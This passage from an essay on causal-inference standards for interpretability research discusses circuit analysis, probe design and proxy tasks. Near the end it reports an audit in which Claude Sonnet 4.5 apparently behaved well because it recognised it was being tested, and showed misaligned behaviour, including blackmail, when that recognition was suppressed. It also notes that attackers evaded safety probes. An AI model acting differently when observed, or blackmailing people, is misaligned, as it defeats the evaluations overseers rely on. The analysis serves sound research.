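| Name the identification strategy | Replacing heads' activations with values from sentences with three unrelated names |
| List the assumptions, with reasons and evidence | (a) The circuit includes every pathway for the task. (b) Patching does not activate parallel circuits. (c) The logit difference captures the behaviour |
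| Test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what would count against it | (a) Fails the hardest completeness test. (b) Fails when the name movers are removed and backup heads take over. (c) Would be in doubt if another measure, such as the probability of the right name, picked out different heads |
| Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails | The 26 heads can do most of the task, but they are not the only heads that matter, and removing a head may not show how much it normally contributes |

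Filling in the table makes the claim weaker and clearer, and most of the evidence was already in the paper. But a list of assumptions can omit something important. Wang and colleagues never edited the feed-forward layers when they tested the circuit, and the model could not do the task at all when they removed all of those layers except the first. The circuit therefore depends on components that the explanation does not cover, and Lin and Liu's three assumptions don't clearly include this dependence.

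The five requirements also leave out the estimand. An author could meet all of them without saying whether "the effect of a head" means the effect of removing it or of restoring it, or which prompts the effect is measured on. Joshi and colleagues want authors to state the estimand, the class of interventions, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

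For the Mary and John circuit, one estimand is the average logit difference over sentences from the 15 templates when only the 26 heads work normally. The interventions replace the outputs of sets of heads with their averages over the three-name sentences. The equivalence class contains every explanation that predicts the same results for those interventions. Readers can see from this class which rival explanations remain, whereas a list of assumptions gives the conditions that would rule them all out.

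How small the class needs to be depends on the use. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier that separates two groups can work with a representation that mixes concepts, as long as a straight boundary still separates the groups. Editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating it from the others.

Both proposals adopt causal inference's practice of stating assumptions, but neither requires exogenous variation. Lin and Liu say they are not importing instrumental variables or any other particular framework. But stating assumptions was only part of what made applied economics more credible. An economist using LaLonde's survey groups could have stated the assumption that trainees and non-trainees were comparable after adjustment and still have got the sign of the effect wrong.

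A probing study could similarly satisfy Lin and Liu by stating that later layers use the information the probe reads and what result would count against this, even if the researchers never intervened on an activation. On the ladder used by Joshi and colleagues, its evidence would be on the lowest rung. But neither proposal requires authors to report what process assigned the edits or inputs, and with what probabilities. For most editing experiments, authors could report this in a sentence, since they wrote the program that made the assignments.

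### Objections to the norm

Lin and Liu ask authors only to state what their experiments already assume, not to adopt a particular econometric method. This is their reply to researchers who may think the field is too young for formal rules.

Authors may fill in the new section without thinking. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones, but they also supply templates for authors to copy, which could encourage perfunctory answers. Their fourth requirement makes such answers easier to give because it lets authors describe a possible test without running it. A requirement to report at least one result would be harder to satisfy with copied text. For example, Wang and colleagues' failed search for a complete circuit is more informative than a statement that they assume completeness.

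Another objection is that interpretability is engineering, so a tool only has to work. Lin and Liu exempt papers that avoid causal language. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini. They report error rates and make no causal claim that the model uses the information the probes read. Joshi and colleagues cite the paper as an example of wording that matches the evidence.

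Engineering claims can still fail outside the conditions of the test. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, so the harmless tokens in a long prompt can outweigh a short harmful passage. For example, if a harmful passage has 10 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero, then the probe misses the passage when the prompt has 40 or more other tokens.

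| Length of prompt | Average over all tokens | Highest average over any 10 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.95 | 4 |

The simple probe detects the short prompt but not the long one. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring part of a prompt, which helped with long inputs. These probes also needed varied training data to work across different kinds of input, and attackers who adapted to them could still often evade them.

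### Does success on a proxy need an assumption?

The most developed alternative to identifying mechanisms is pragmatic interpretability, which judges research by whether it helps with a measurable task. Barez and colleagues list it as one of six orientations and consider none of them best for every purpose. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested, and looks for a proxy task to measure progress with current models.

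The team partly shares Lin and Liu's complaint about validation scores. It spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders' reconstructions more accurate for a given number of active features. It later concluded that it had learned little from these scores about what autoencoders were good for. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

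Researchers can also test an explanation with a proxy task. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The prediction was correct, but it follows from any explanation in which the model relies on repetition, whichever heads are involved. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

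Google DeepMind's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When the team subtracted a vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The team only partly understood the model, and a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better than the more elaborate methods.

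But in the same example, several vectors completely stopped the model from voicing suspicion without leading it to blackmail anyone, while others that stopped it equally well did lead to blackmail. Success on the proxy of stopping voiced suspicion therefore can't show which vector reveals how the model would behave in real use. Choosing the vector that produces the most misconduct would partly decide the result in advance, and Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey's team avoids optimising for misconduct.

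Joshi and colleagues argue that, in general, success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. This is an assumption about both identification and external validity. Google DeepMind acknowledges the risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly write "I should lie now". It would do perfectly on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. The team recommends looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and testing on other kinds of data.

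Kramár and colleagues could follow that advice because long prompts already exist. Google DeepMind's goals mostly concern future models, which it expects to differ from current ones in important ways. Until those models exist, researchers have to assume that whatever makes a method work on the proxy will still be present in them. Researchers can make this assumption easier to check by stating what they think makes the method work. Others can then look for current models that lack it and test whether the method fails on them.
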